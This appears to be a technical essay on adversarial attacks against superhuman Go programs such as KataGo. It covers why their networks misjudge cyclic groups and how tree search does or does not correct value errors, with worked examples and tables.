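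Exploitability is also a blunt measure in Go. If an agent always plays the same move in the same position and draws are impossible, its exploitability is either 0 or 1. A best response always wins with one colour, because perfect play wins from that side. It also wins with the other colour if the opponent can steer the agent into a position where it makes a losing mistake. No program plays Go perfectly, so the agent's exploitability is almost certainly 1. Programs that vary their moves can fall in between, but it is more useful to ask how much work it takes to find a winning strategy. Timbers and colleagues illustrate this with two poker strategies that have almost identical exploitability, 1.01 and 1.00. One always folds, and the training curves show that the other is harder to learn to exploit.

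### Adding stones to a position

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* takes a different approach and looks for errors in single positions. As the previous section mentioned, Lan and colleagues add one or two stones that should make no difference. They use KataGo with 800 search passes as an examiner to decide what counts as making no difference, and then proceed as follows:

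1. Take a recorded game and work backwards from its final position.
2. List the "meaningless" stones, which lie inside one player's territory and change the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by at most 10 percentage points.
3. Add one such stone, or one of each colour, and leave the same player to move.
4. Run the target agent on the edited position. If its estimate is still close to the examiner's estimate for the original, discard the position. This filter removes over 99% of the candidates before the slow examiner has to look at them.
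5. Count a success if the target was within 15 points of the examiner on the original position and is at least 50 points off on the edited one.

They use a similar test for moves, in which the target must switch from a good move to one that loses at least 50 points. The examiner also runs on a KataGo network and might be wrong too, so they make it consider the position after the original best move. In one example, black can capture a large white group by playing at E1. After the edit, KataGo with 50 passes plays at E11 instead to save four of its own stones, because the prior for E1 has become too small for the search to find the move.

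The attacks' success rates are the share of games in which at least one edited position worked, out of about 600,000 candidates per game on average. The 58% reported earlier for two stones and 50 passes therefore means that 11 of 19 games had at least one edited position with a badly wrong value, not that 58% of such positions did. A very short search sometimes didn't help. With one added stone, the attack on KataGo's choice of move succeeded in 16 of the 19 games without search, in all 19 with 5 passes, and in 4 with 50.

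Three amateurs reviewed 100 of the examples. After a short look, they agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could also confirm all the wrong moves by networks without search, but only 70% of those by agents with search, whose mistakes were subtler.

The edited move history makes it look as if KataGo had just chosen a pointless move, which is why Wang and colleagues call these positions unrealistic. They add that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Results from Lan and colleagues partly support the point about histories. In the E1 example, KataGo finds the right move even without search if the history ends with white's real last move. When they averaged the network's priors with those from a reordered history, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89%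 with two. The history therefore explains part of the effect, but it is unclear how much would remain without any history, because half of each average still came from the edited history.

Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't steer an agent into the positions they find. Their results therefore set no lower bound on exploitability, which depends only on positions that an opponent can bring about in play. They objected that the passing adversary wins only because the scoring leaves dead stones on the board. This objection doesn't apply to the cyclic adversary, which captures the stones.

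Unlike a match, their method can test the value and policy heads separately on positions where the right answer is known. One added stone was enough to make KataGo's value head badly wrong in 99% of games, but it changed the policy head's choice to a losing move in only 70%. Of the four programs they tested without search, KataGo was by far the strongest player and had the most robust policy head, but its value head was easier to fool than those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

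## Why do Go networks misjudge cyclic groups?

KataGo judges almost every kind of group better than any human, yet it overlooks threats a beginner could see to a large ring of its own stones. David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks the network counts the ring's liberties several times over and so judges the ring safe. Experiments with edited positions support his view that the closed ring itself triggers the error. It is less certain that the error lies in counting, and a network built without convolutions has the same weakness.

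### The failure on the board

The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team went through a typical game in which the cyclic adversary, playing white, beat the patched KataGo at 1,600 visits per move:

1. At move 20 the adversary starts to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones are dead. Elsewhere it plays mostly near the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo.
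2. From move 74 it uses the "dead" stones to begin an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves it surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left, while those stones link up into a ring.
3. Until move 189 KataGo could save the ring and win by a huge margin. The moves that do so are simple enough for someone who has played for a few months. KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary's move 189 makes escape impossible. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no way back.

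Completing the ring can be the right move. In one of Kellin Pelrine's wins against KataGo at 100,000 visits, it was KataGo's best move in the position he had set up by move 95. KataGo's mistake comes later, when it fails to respond as the attacker closes in from outside, sometimes long before the capture. In a game against JBXKata005, the ring still had several liberties when it became impossible to save, and Pelrine captured it nearly 40 moves later.

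KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often collapses from above 99% one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly first, for example during a ko fight. The adversary's estimate is less confident and changes much more slowly.

### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu's explanation starts from the fact that each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. Information about the far end of a group therefore reaches a stone step by step, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. Each layer also has its own weights, so the network has to learn every step separately.

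Wu argues that under these constraints, training could easily arrive at a simple method of counting liberties. At each stone, the network would keep a running total for each direction. The total it passes west would be the total that arrived from the east plus the liberties the stone touches. It would do the same in the other directions.

This works for a group shaped like a tree, in which exactly one path connects any two stones. Each liberty reaches a given stone by a single route, so the totals stop growing once the count from the farthest stone has arrived. In a ring, the same liberty reaches a stone from both sides, and the counts keep circulating.

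In this invented example, X has a ring of 20 stones with four liberties, one in the middle of each side:

```
. . . . . O . . . . .
. . O O O . O O O . .
. O X X X X X X X O .
. O X O O O O O X O .
O . X O . O . O X . O
. O X O O O O O X O .
. O X X X X X X X O .
. . O O O . O O O . .
. . . . . O . . . . .
```

The ring's top left corner stone touches no liberties itself, so its count consists entirely of what arrives from the two sides. If totals move one stone per layer, the count develops as follows:

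| Layers | Arriving clockwise | Arriving anticlockwise | Count at the corner stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

After ten layers the count is correct. After 20 layers it has doubled, because each liberty has arrived once from each side. By layer 40 every liberty has gone round twice in both directions, so the ring appears to have 16 liberties instead of four.

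If an O replaces the ring's bottom right corner stone, the remaining 19 X stones are still connected and still have four liberties, but they no longer form a loop. The count at the top left stone reaches four after nine layers and stays there.

Such an error matters most in a capturing race, in which two groups can't both survive and each player tries to fill the other group's liberties first. Suppose X can save the ring only by capturing one of O's outer groups, which takes seven moves because the group has seven liberties. O needs four moves to capture the ring, so X loses it even if X moves first. A network that evaluates the ring as if it had 16 liberties would predict that X wins the race comfortably.

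The example is much simpler than anything a trained network would do, and it only shows how a method that is correct on ordinary groups can badly misjudge a ring, always by overestimating its safety. To count a ring correctly, the network would have to track where each contribution came from or which part of the ring it had already covered. Wu expects this to take more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn. He doesn't expect trouble with small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers are enough to recognise them and they appear in nearly every game.

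Wu was over 70% confident that this account is qualitatively right, though he said details might be wrong. He thought the failure came mainly from combining a convolutional network with too few examples.

### Evidence from edited positions

Wu's best evidence comes from comparing closed rings around an enemy group with positions that differ little except that the surrounding stones don't link back to themselves. A diagonal cut can open a ring without releasing the group inside. In the example above, replacing the corner stone opens the ring, but the O stones inside touch the new O stone only diagonally and remain cut off. KataGo consistently misjudged the closed rings but had no trouble with the open ones. This held whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the group inside.

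Wang and colleagues made similar edits. In a position they constructed by hand, they opened the ring by swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones. The swap didn't change the score, the best next moves, or any group's safety or liberties. In a position from a real game, they opened the ring by recolouring one stone, which changed the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the closed and open rings completely differently.

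KataGo solves plenty of life-and-death problems where a group has liberties on the inside. These comparisons answer the objection that this counts against Wu's account. Wu replied that it supports his account, because KataGo handles inside liberties well until a large ring is present. After the diagonal cut, KataGo judges the enemy stones correctly even though they are just as trapped as before. This is also evidence against the idea that KataGo simply treats everything behind a wall of its own stones as its territory.

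However, the edits show what triggers the error and not how the network arrives at it. Two observations fit the counting story less well.

The Go expert examined ten games that the adversary lost and found that in every one the adversary had induced either a closed ring or a ring with one stone missing. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network treats both as rings. On a strict reading of Wu's hypothesis, the network should count correctly when the ring has a gap, because totals can't cross it. But Go players often treat two stones as connected when the opponent can't separate them, and the network may have learned to pass totals across such gaps.

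The other difficulty is that Wu built liberty marks into KataGo's inputs, so the network has to work out only numbers above three. A mistake in those larger counts would fit the game against JBXKata005, in which the ring was lost while it still had several liberties. But it wouldn't explain why KataGo's estimate often stays above 99% until one move before the capture. An attacker normally fills liberties one at a time, so by then the inputs should have marked the ring as having three liberties and then two. The network must either give these marks too little weight or have another reason to consider the ring safe.

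### How rare are large rings?

Wu estimates that large rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, not counting those that are safe for some other reason. He says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. A method of counting that fails only on such rings would work in more than 99.9% of games, so correcting it would hardly reduce the training loss.

Even if cyclic groups appeared in only 0.1% of games, the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked would have trained on about 57,000 games containing them, out of about 57 million. But the number of useful examples could be far smaller, because in self-play the opponent shares the misjudgement and may never try to capture the group.

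Wu's figure is an estimate, but he has some indirect evidence for it. After KataGo's training run was changed to start a few tenths of a percent of its games from positions with rings, the network's evaluations of many such positions shifted dramatically within two months. Wu concluded that rings must previously have appeared in a much smaller share of games. A direct count should be possible, since KataGo's self-play games can be downloaded and Tseng and colleagues used some of them in their experiments.

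### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues also examined what changes inside KataGo's network when a ring opens. Each layer they looked at has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number, called an activation, for every point of the board. They ran the network on two nearly identical positions and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They did this for four pairs of positions:

- a hand-made position in which the ring is dead, with the ring closed and open
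- a position from a human's game against KataGo, also with a dead ring, closed and open
- a position based on one of the adversary's games, in which the ring is alive, and moving one stone leaves it open but still possible to close
- a control pair based on the same game, in which the ring is already broken and moving a stone affects neither the ring nor the state of the game

In layer 26, two or three channels stood out because their activations changed across the entire board when the ring opened. The same channels stood out in all three pairs with a closed ring, though more faintly where the ring was alive. They didn't stand out in the control pair, and earlier layers showed no similar pattern.

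In a second comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the position from the human's game fixed and ran nine versions of KataGo's network on it, taken from successive stages of training. The last two had trained on positions with rings. All nine were similar up to about layer 11. After that, the most recent version gradually diverged from the others, most clearly from layers 21 and 22 onwards. In layer 26, the same channels that reacted when the ring opened also differed between this version and the network that lost to the adversary.

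The control pair makes it unlikely that these channels react to just any small edit. But four pairs are a small sample, and the study doesn't show what the channels represent or whether they cause the wrong value. If they held a count of the ring's liberties, the difference should be concentrated on the ring's stones. A difference across the whole board looks more like an overall judgement, such as which player is ahead, which KataGo's whole-board layers could have spread to every point. The channels might therefore only reflect an earlier error. Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem, because the networks already diverge in earlier layers.

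One way to test this would be to run the network on the closed ring, but with the activations in these channels replaced by those from the open ring. If KataGo then judged the ring correctly, the channels would be at least part of how the ring affects the value. If the value stayed wrong, they would be a side effect.

Researchers could look for the liberty count in a network using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property of the position from a layer's activations. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) applied such probes to two Go policy networks. It found simple board patterns in the early layers, while the concepts that human players use in commentary were easiest to read from later ones. Researchers could train a probe to count liberties on ordinary groups, then apply it to rings. If Wu is right, the probe should give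 too many liberties for a closed ring and the correct number once the ring is open.

Such a probe might also find no clear count. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks down a value network's estimate into the effects of particular combinations of stones. Professional players found some of the combinations sensible, but couldn't see why others should favour the player that the network favoured. KataGo's value head may likewise estimate a group's safety from a mixture of cues, without anything a person would call counting.

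### A network without convolutions

If convolutions cause the errors, a network without them should judge rings better. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the main body of KataGo's network with a vision transformer. Theirs divides the board into patches of two by two points. In every layer, each patch can draw information directly from any other patch, so information doesn't have to travel from stone to stone.

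The transformer kept KataGo's inputs and output heads and learned from scratch through its own self-play games. Tseng and colleagues trained networks of 4, 8 and then 16 layers, training each larger network on the smaller ones' games before it began its own self-play. The whole run took about 563 GPU-days. The final agent was weaker than KataGo at the same number of visits, but they estimate that it matches the best humans at 32,768 visits and surpasses them at 65,536. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a complicated opening that early versions of KataGo also played poorly.

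The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this agent at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In one of these games, described on the project's page *Vision transformer*, the adversary claims the centre at move 17. The transformer surrounds the adversary's central stones and completes its ring at move 248. It also captures the stones inside, but the adversary builds a new group in the empty space. By move 283 the ring can no longer be saved, and the adversary captures it at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, and found this easier than beating the versions of KataGo that had trained on rings.

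By the end, the adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer, although the extra training against the transformer took only 409 GPU-days. The amount of computation matters little for explaining the weakness.

The transformer also fails on small boards, which makes it less likely that a lack of depth is the main problem. If 16 layers were too few to analyse a whole 19 by 19 board, smaller boards should help, but the adversary beat the transformer on boards as small as 13 by 13. Tseng and colleagues also constructed an 11 by 11 position that was winning for black. At 512 visits, the transformer gave white a 79.9% chance of winning on average over ten trials. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With the ring closed and 2,048 visits, it was 6.5%, so search could correct the error in this position. They don't rule out that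 a much deeper transformer would do better.

The adversary that had trained against the transformer also easily beat a small convolutional network trained with the same settings as the transformer, so its attack wasn't specific to transformers. Both networks became stronger and more vulnerable as they trained. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust at equal strength.

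Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause of the weakness, or more precisely, that a network can have it without them. Wu's reason for expecting a step-by-step count doesn't apply to a transformer, which connects patches directly, but a transformer could still count liberties twice. If two patches each hold a partial total for the same group, the network needs information about whether the totals overlap before it adds them, and direct connections don't provide it. Wu had said before the experiment that he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. The two kinds of network may also misjudge rings for different reasons, although a shared cause is the simplest assumption.

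### What causes are left?

Because convolutions aren't needed to explain the misjudgment, Tseng and colleagues suggest that the cause is AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally. Their transformer learned by self-play, as KataGo did, so testing it can't show which of the two is responsible.

Networks that learned from a fixed collection of games would be more informative. Tseng and colleagues mention one, ResTNet (2024), which combines convolutions with a transformer and learned from games by humans and by convolutional Go programs. It was more robust than an ordinary convolutional network on a set of positions with rings, but still vulnerable. This suggests that a network can develop the weakness without playing against itself. However, some of ResTNet's training games came from programs that probably already had the weakness, so self-play may have contributed indirectly.

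Some evidence also suggests that rings are an extreme case of a broader difficulty with large groups. Wang and colleagues describe a different attack that the cyclic adversary used against KataGo without search, partway through the adversary's training. The adversary got KataGo to build a large group with few liberties and surrounded it with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo then often filled one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and lost both on the next move. The large group was sometimes a ring, but more often not. Go programs have also overlooked the capture of very large groups in slightly unusual positions.

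These mistakes suggest that networks learn to judge capturing races from ordinary groups and generalise poorly to unusual ones. The closed ring must also contribute, because large groups in general can't account for all of the weakness. The earlier attack almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits, while the later attack on rings won most of its games at that setting.

Rarity also can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo plays well in many positions that are rare in training. Rarity explains why training doesn't remove the error, but not why the network makes it. Double counting also predicts that the network will overestimate a ring's safety rather than underestimate it, which rarity doesn't. This is weaker evidence for double counting than it seems, because an adversary would mainly find overestimates, since a ring that KataGo wrongly judged lost would be harder to turn into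 a sudden capture.

The most plausible account combines these causes. A network learns a shortcut for judging a group's safety because it works in nearly every game, and self-play produces too few contested rings to expose the shortcut's failure. Convolutions may make a faulty shortcut easier to learn, but they aren't required. It isn't known whether the shortcut is a liberty count, but this could be tested fairly simply by supplying the correct count as an input. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a program whose inputs distinguish every number of liberties from one to seven and group eight or more together. If a KataGo-style network trained with these inputs judged rings correctly, that would be strong evidence for Wu's hypothesis. If it still rated a ring with four liberties as safe, miscounting could not be the main cause.

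## What happens to a wrong value as search goes deeper?

Searching deeper does not by itself correct a wrong value. KataGo never acts on a single estimate from its value network, and at 512 visits per move it combines about 512 of them. But search corrects a value error only if it reaches finished games or positions that the network evaluates correctly, and if those results then outweigh the wrong ones as values are passed back to the root.

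### The worst case at any depth

Suppose that a search looks ahead a fixed number of moves, and that each of the network's estimates at the end is within ε of the true value. If the search uses minimax, its value for the root is also within ε of the truth. The proof goes up one level at a time:

1. Where the agent moves, the true value of the position is the highest true value among the next positions. No estimate is more than ε too high, so the highest estimate can't be more than ε too high either.
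2. The estimate for the best next position is at most ε too low, so the highest estimate can't be more than ε too low.
3. Where the opponent moves, the same argument works with the lowest value in place of the highest.
4. Repeating these steps up to the root leaves the limit at ε, whether the tree has two levels or two hundred.

No one can improve this limit without further assumptions, because if the network overestimates every final position by exactly ε, the root value is too high by the same amount at every depth.

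In Go with a komi of 7.5, the true value of every position is +1 or −1. If the maximum error ε were below 1, every winning move would get a positive value and every losing move a negative one, so the agent would never pick a losing move when it had a winning one. But when KataGo gives the owner of a doomed ring a 99% chance of winning, its value is +0.98, while the true value is −1. That is an error of 1.98 out of a possible 2, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

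The averages in MCTS don't even have this guarantee. Suppose the opponent has one winning reply and one losing reply, the network evaluates both correctly, and search has visited them equally often. The average is 0, although the position is lost. The average approaches the true value only as search concentrates its visits on the winning reply.

### Why the usual error bounds don't help in Go

In many textbook problems, rewards arrive throughout the task, and each step of delay multiplies their worth by a discount factor γ below 1. An estimate made h steps ahead is therefore multiplied by γ^h, and so is its error. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) states this as a theorem for problems in which the agent can't fully observe its situation. If the estimates are wrong by at most ε, the value after D steps of lookahead is wrong by at most γ^D · ε. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.37ε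 after a hundred steps and 0.018ε after four hundred.

The value at the root is not the whole story, because an agent decides again at every step and its losses can add up. The policy loss is the gap between the best achievable total reward and what the agent actually gets. A result by Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the following limit for an agent that always looks h steps ahead:

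policy loss ≤ γ^h · (largest error of the value function)

It holds under a condition that Efroni and colleagues call h-greedy consistency, which requires that following the agent's chosen policy for one more step never lowers the lookahead's estimate. The condition implies that these estimates never exceed what the agent goes on to earn, so it excludes overestimates like KataGo's. Efroni and colleagues show that subtracting a large enough constant from all the values satisfies the condition, because the discount shrinks the constant a little more with each step. Without a discount, subtracting the constant makes no difference, and their formula for it divides by 1 − γ, which is then zero.

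*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound that doesn't need this condition. For H steps of lookahead,

policy loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ^H) · (model error + ½ · search error + γ^H · ε)

An exact simulator removes the model error. If the search also finds the best H-step plan, only the last term remains. The table gives the resulting limits for γ = 0.99.

| Steps of lookahead | γ^H | Limit on the policy loss |
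|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 18.9ε |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.2ε |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.04ε |

As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the limit grows without bound. In Go, γ is 1 because a win after 300 moves is worth as much as a win after 100. Discounting therefore doesn't shrink the approximation error in Go, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AlphaZero's search as shrinking it by a factor of γ per level.

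Lookahead still helps in board games. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, considers it the main reason for the success of AlphaZero-style chess programs, ahead of the trained network. Lookahead probably helps because positions deeper in the tree are often easier to judge, so ε is smaller there. For example, once a player captures a cyclic group, the network has an ordinary position to evaluate.

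A search that reaches the end of the game needs no estimates. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) studies tasks of fixed length without a discount. The agent looks ahead exactly and corrects a table of stored values as it plays. The paper's upper limit on the total reward lost during learning is proportional to (H − h)/h, where H is now the length of the task and h the lookahead, so it falls to zero when h equals H. But KataGo can't store a separate value for every position in Go, and in the middle of a game its search seldom gets near the end.

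### Which errors does averaging remove?

If the errors in different positions are unrelated, averaging over many positions mostly cancels them. For example, if the error in one position has a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in the average over 100 positions has a standard deviation of 0.2/√100 = 0.02. But if the network also overestimates every position by the same amount, the average is too high by that amount, however many positions search adds.

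More generally, if each error has standard deviation σ and any two of them have correlation ρ, the error of an average over n positions has standard deviation

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.142 for 100 positions and 0.141 for a million.

A misjudged ring produces a shared error, because the ring is still there in nearly all the positions that search reaches before the capture. If the network overestimates each of these positions by about 1.98, the average of its estimates is also about 1.98 too high, and the errors don't cancel as Silver and colleagues expected.

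*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) makes the more favourable assumption that evaluation errors are normally distributed, unbiased, and independent across positions and moves. A normal distribution fitted the errors in the paper's MCTS experiments reasonably well, but this doesn't show that the errors are independent, and a mistake confined to very rare positions would hardly affect the fit.

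### Choosing the best of many estimates

Even when errors are unrelated and average zero, search can overestimate a position's value if it picks the highest estimate instead of averaging. Suppose an agent has ten moves that are all truly worth 0, and the errors in its estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.15 on average, because it belongs to the move with the most positive error. With a hundred moves, it will be about 0.25.

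The opponent's choices bias the value downward. Suppose each of the ten moves has ten replies, all truly worth 0, and the estimates of the positions after those replies have the same errors as before. Minimax takes the lowest estimate at the opponent's turn, which averages −0.15. The agent then takes the highest of the ten resulting values, and the root value is about −0.07. The two biases partly cancel, and the remaining bias depends on who chooses last and from how many moves.

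The opponent's turn also limits large overestimates. Under minimax, a losing move keeps its high value only if the network overestimates the position after every reply that refutes it. When there are several refutations, unrelated errors rarely cover them all, but a shared error affects all of them at once. Training an adversary adds another round of selection, because over many games it reinforces the lines of play in which KataGo's overestimate survives KataGo's own search.

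Oren and colleagues propose to make the choice less sensitive to noise. Their method takes each move's estimated advantage over the current policy and multiplies it by

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ is the uncertainty of the estimate and τ the typical size of real advantages. If the two are equal, the advantage is halved. If σ is three times τ, a tenth of it is left. This improved overall performance in their experiments, which included chess and Go on a 9 by 9 board. But the method needs to know which estimates are uncertain, and KataGo's estimate for a doomed ring often stays high and steady until just before the capture.

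### How many visits does a correction need?

Suppose the opponent threatens to capture a large group, and the agent can either defend it or ignore the threat. Defending wins (+1), and the network values it at 0.95. Ignoring the threat loses (−1), but the network values it at 0.99, as if the group were safe. Without search, the agent ignores the threat.

With search, some visits below "ignore" end in positions after the capture, where the network correctly returns −1. If these make up a share f of the visits and the rest still return 0.99, the average is

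0.99 · (1 − f) − f = 0.99 − 1.99f

| Share of visits after the capture | Average for "ignore" | Move with the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | Ignore |
| 1% | 0.970 | Ignore |
| 2% | 0.9502 | Ignore, just |
| 3% | 0.930 | Defend |
| 10% | 0.791 | Defend |

The order of the two moves changes when about 2% (0.04/1.99) of the visits below "ignore" end after the capture. The share is so small because the network gives the two moves almost equal values. If it had valued defending at only 0.5, the share would have to be about 25%.

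Even then, "defend" needs more visits than "ignore" before the agent will play it. If "ignore" has 1,000 visits and "defend" has 200 when their averages cross, "defend" needs more than 800 further visits.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, derive a formula for how slowly an average recovers from early mistakes. In their case a winning move looks bad at first. For a losing move that looks good, the same calculation runs as follows: if the move has n visits with average v, and every later visit returns −1, its average falls to a target t after

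n · (v − t) / (1 + t)

more visits. With 1,000 visits at 0.99, it takes 21 more to fall below 0.95 and 990 more to reach 0. With 100,000 visits, it takes 2,052 more to fall below 0.95. The later the search finds the refutation, the more visits it needs to correct the average.

Minimax corrects a wrong value faster in the simplest case. If the opponent's next move captures the group, one visit to that reply changes the value of "ignore" from 0.99 to −1. But if the opponent needs two moves, the agent has a turn in between. All its moves there lose, but each keeps a value near 0.99 until search follows it to the capture. Minimax assumes that the agent will choose the best of them, so "ignore" stays near 0.99 until search has refuted them all. With 200 legal moves at that turn, search must reach 200 separate captures. If the opponent needs three moves, it must reach 40,000. Chess programmers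 call this the horizon effect, in which delaying a loss beyond the reach of search looks the same as preventing it.

An averaging search has a similar problem. As soon as it refutes one of the agent's delaying moves, the selection formula sends visits to another that still looks good, which keeps f low. Ramanujan and colleagues calculate that even with two moves per position, the losing side can make the search examine 2^(d/2) separate lines before it establishes a win d levels deep. In practice the policy network narrows the choice of moves, which helps if it favours the capturing moves but makes the win harder to find if it gives them low probability.

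Minimax responds to a wrongly low value as quickly as to a correct one. Suppose search has made 1,000 visits below "defend" and one of the opponent's immediate replies leads to a position that the network wrongly values at −1. Minimax would lower the value of "defend" to −1, and the agent would leave the threat unanswered. Averaging would lower it only from 0.950 to 0.948. Ramanujan and colleagues think a better backup than averaging may exist, but describe simple minimaxing as "very brittle".

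### Games in which deeper search plays worse

Deeper search can fail to correct an error, but it can also make decisions worse, which researchers call lookahead pathology. Beal, Nau and Pearl discovered and analysed the effect in artificial games in the early 1980s (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*). In the classic version of these games, the designer assigns a win or a loss to each final position independently of its neighbours.

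Minimax can multiply errors in such a game. Suppose the evaluation confuses wins and losses in 10% of positions, independently. If a player has ten moves and all of them lose, a single mistake among the ten makes the position look won. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, so searching one level deeper raises the error rate for such positions from 10% to 65%. According to *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013), deeper search makes decisions increasingly random in a large class of games, unless the search reaches the end of the game. In the same paper, changing the evaluation function removed the pathology from one of these games, called board splitting.

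Real games are different because a position usually resembles the ones that follow it. A player who is far ahead now will probably still be ahead in three moves. *Research Re* (2024) notes that deeper minimax search works poorly without a strong correlation between the values of a position and its successors, but that several studies have linked deeper search to better play. Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found that pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse play, was most pronounced in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function that distinguishes only a few values. It was not widespread in real games, though it occurred in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game kalah.

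Correlation between the true values of neighbouring positions helps here, but correlation between the network's errors hurts, as the averages over misjudged rings showed.

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether MCTS can be pathological too, using UCT, its most popular form, which explores without a policy network's priors. In a won position in their artificial games, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the critical rate. At a rate of 0 every move keeps the win, and at 1 only one does.

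In games with a critical rate of 1, averaging can go wrong even if every evaluation is perfect. Take a game with two moves per position, where one move at the root wins and the other loses. Following the rules of the game downwards gives these shares of positions that are truly won for the player at the root:

| Levels below the root | Below the winning move | Below the losing move | Difference |
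|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% | 3.1 points |

If search spreads its visits evenly, most of them go to the deepest level, where the two moves look almost alike. More search then makes the moves' averages harder to tell apart. The paper's theorem guarantees pathology if the exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a search of N positions. For N = 100 that is about 330, which is very large, but much smaller constants also caused pathology in the experiments.

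These experiments used games 50 moves deep, with 500 games per setting and between 10 and 100,000 passes of search. The evaluations were random draws modelled on those of the chess engine Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually led to worse decisions at every setting tested. At 0.9 the effect was clearest with many moves per position and strong exploration, and at 0.5 it was almost absent. The effect also appeared with minimax, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

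About 40 to 50% of chess positions sampled 10 and 36 moves into the game (counting each player's moves separately) had a critical rate above 0.9, judged by deep Stockfish searches. Chess programs don't necessarily get worse with more time, though, because in real games the critical rate varies and evaluation errors aren't random draws. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect occurs in real applications, and recommend plotting decision quality against search budget before relying on MCTS. KataGo's ordinary strength rises steadily with visits, and its priors and selection formula concentrate the search much more than the theorem assumes.

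### Search traps

A search trap is a position in which a plausible move gives the opponent a fairly short forced win. In a soft trap, the opponent gains a large advantage instead of a win. In a chess example from Ramanujan and colleagues, Black is in check and a two-level minimax search moves the king into the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps Black's rook. Black can hold out for a few moves, but at best has to give up queen and rook for White's queen. An eight-level search correctly advances a pawn, which stops White's threat.

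Such positions are common. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, the team found at least one position where searches of two and eight levels disagreed significantly about the value of the best move. Traps may help explain why UCT did badly in their chess experiments. With GNU Chess's evaluation function, UCT with 50,000 passes was only about as strong as a two-level minimax search using the same function. UCT may visit the one reply that matters too few times, whereas minimax examines every reply to a fixed depth.

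They then built traps into artificial trees with two moves per position. The correct move at the root leads to a forced win, but positions below it average 0 apart from the winning lines. The wrong move leads to a forced loss, and positions below it average 0.5 apart from the opponent's winning lines. The figures below show how many passes UCT needed when the agent's own winning plan was short.

| Depth of the opponent's refutation | First estimates favoured the right move | First estimates favoured the trap |
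|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 36 | 148 |
| Medium | 77 | 610 |
| Deep | 560 | 3,800 |

A deep refutation made the search much slower, even when the first estimates favored the right move, because the search still spent 40% of its visits in the trap. Those visits also biased the average at the root, so later results had to outweigh them.

A threatened ring is a trap of this kind with an especially deep refutation. In the expert's example game, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came more than 100 moves before the end. These trees also understate the difficulty because their values are random. The errors vary from position to position, so a few more visits show that the trap is worse than it looked, whereas KataGo's network can repeat the same error in every position until the capture.

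### Correcting the network during the search

An ordinary search doesn't use what it learns in one branch to correct the network's estimates in another. If it discovers that a group is dead after one sequence of moves, it may have to rediscover this after every other sequence. KataGo has a feature called subtree value bias correction that addresses this problem while the search runs:

1. Group the positions in the tree by the local pattern of stones around the last move.
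2. For each group, compare the network's original estimates with the averages that search has since obtained below those positions.
3. Shift the network's estimates in the group by part of the average difference, including the estimates for new positions with the same pattern.

Suppose the network gave several positions in one group a value of 0.6, but the search below them averaged 0.3. If the program corrects by a third of the difference, then the next time the network rates a position in that group at 0.6, the program uses 0.5 instead. The network's weights stay the same. In ordinary play, this method adds perhaps 20 to 60 Elo.

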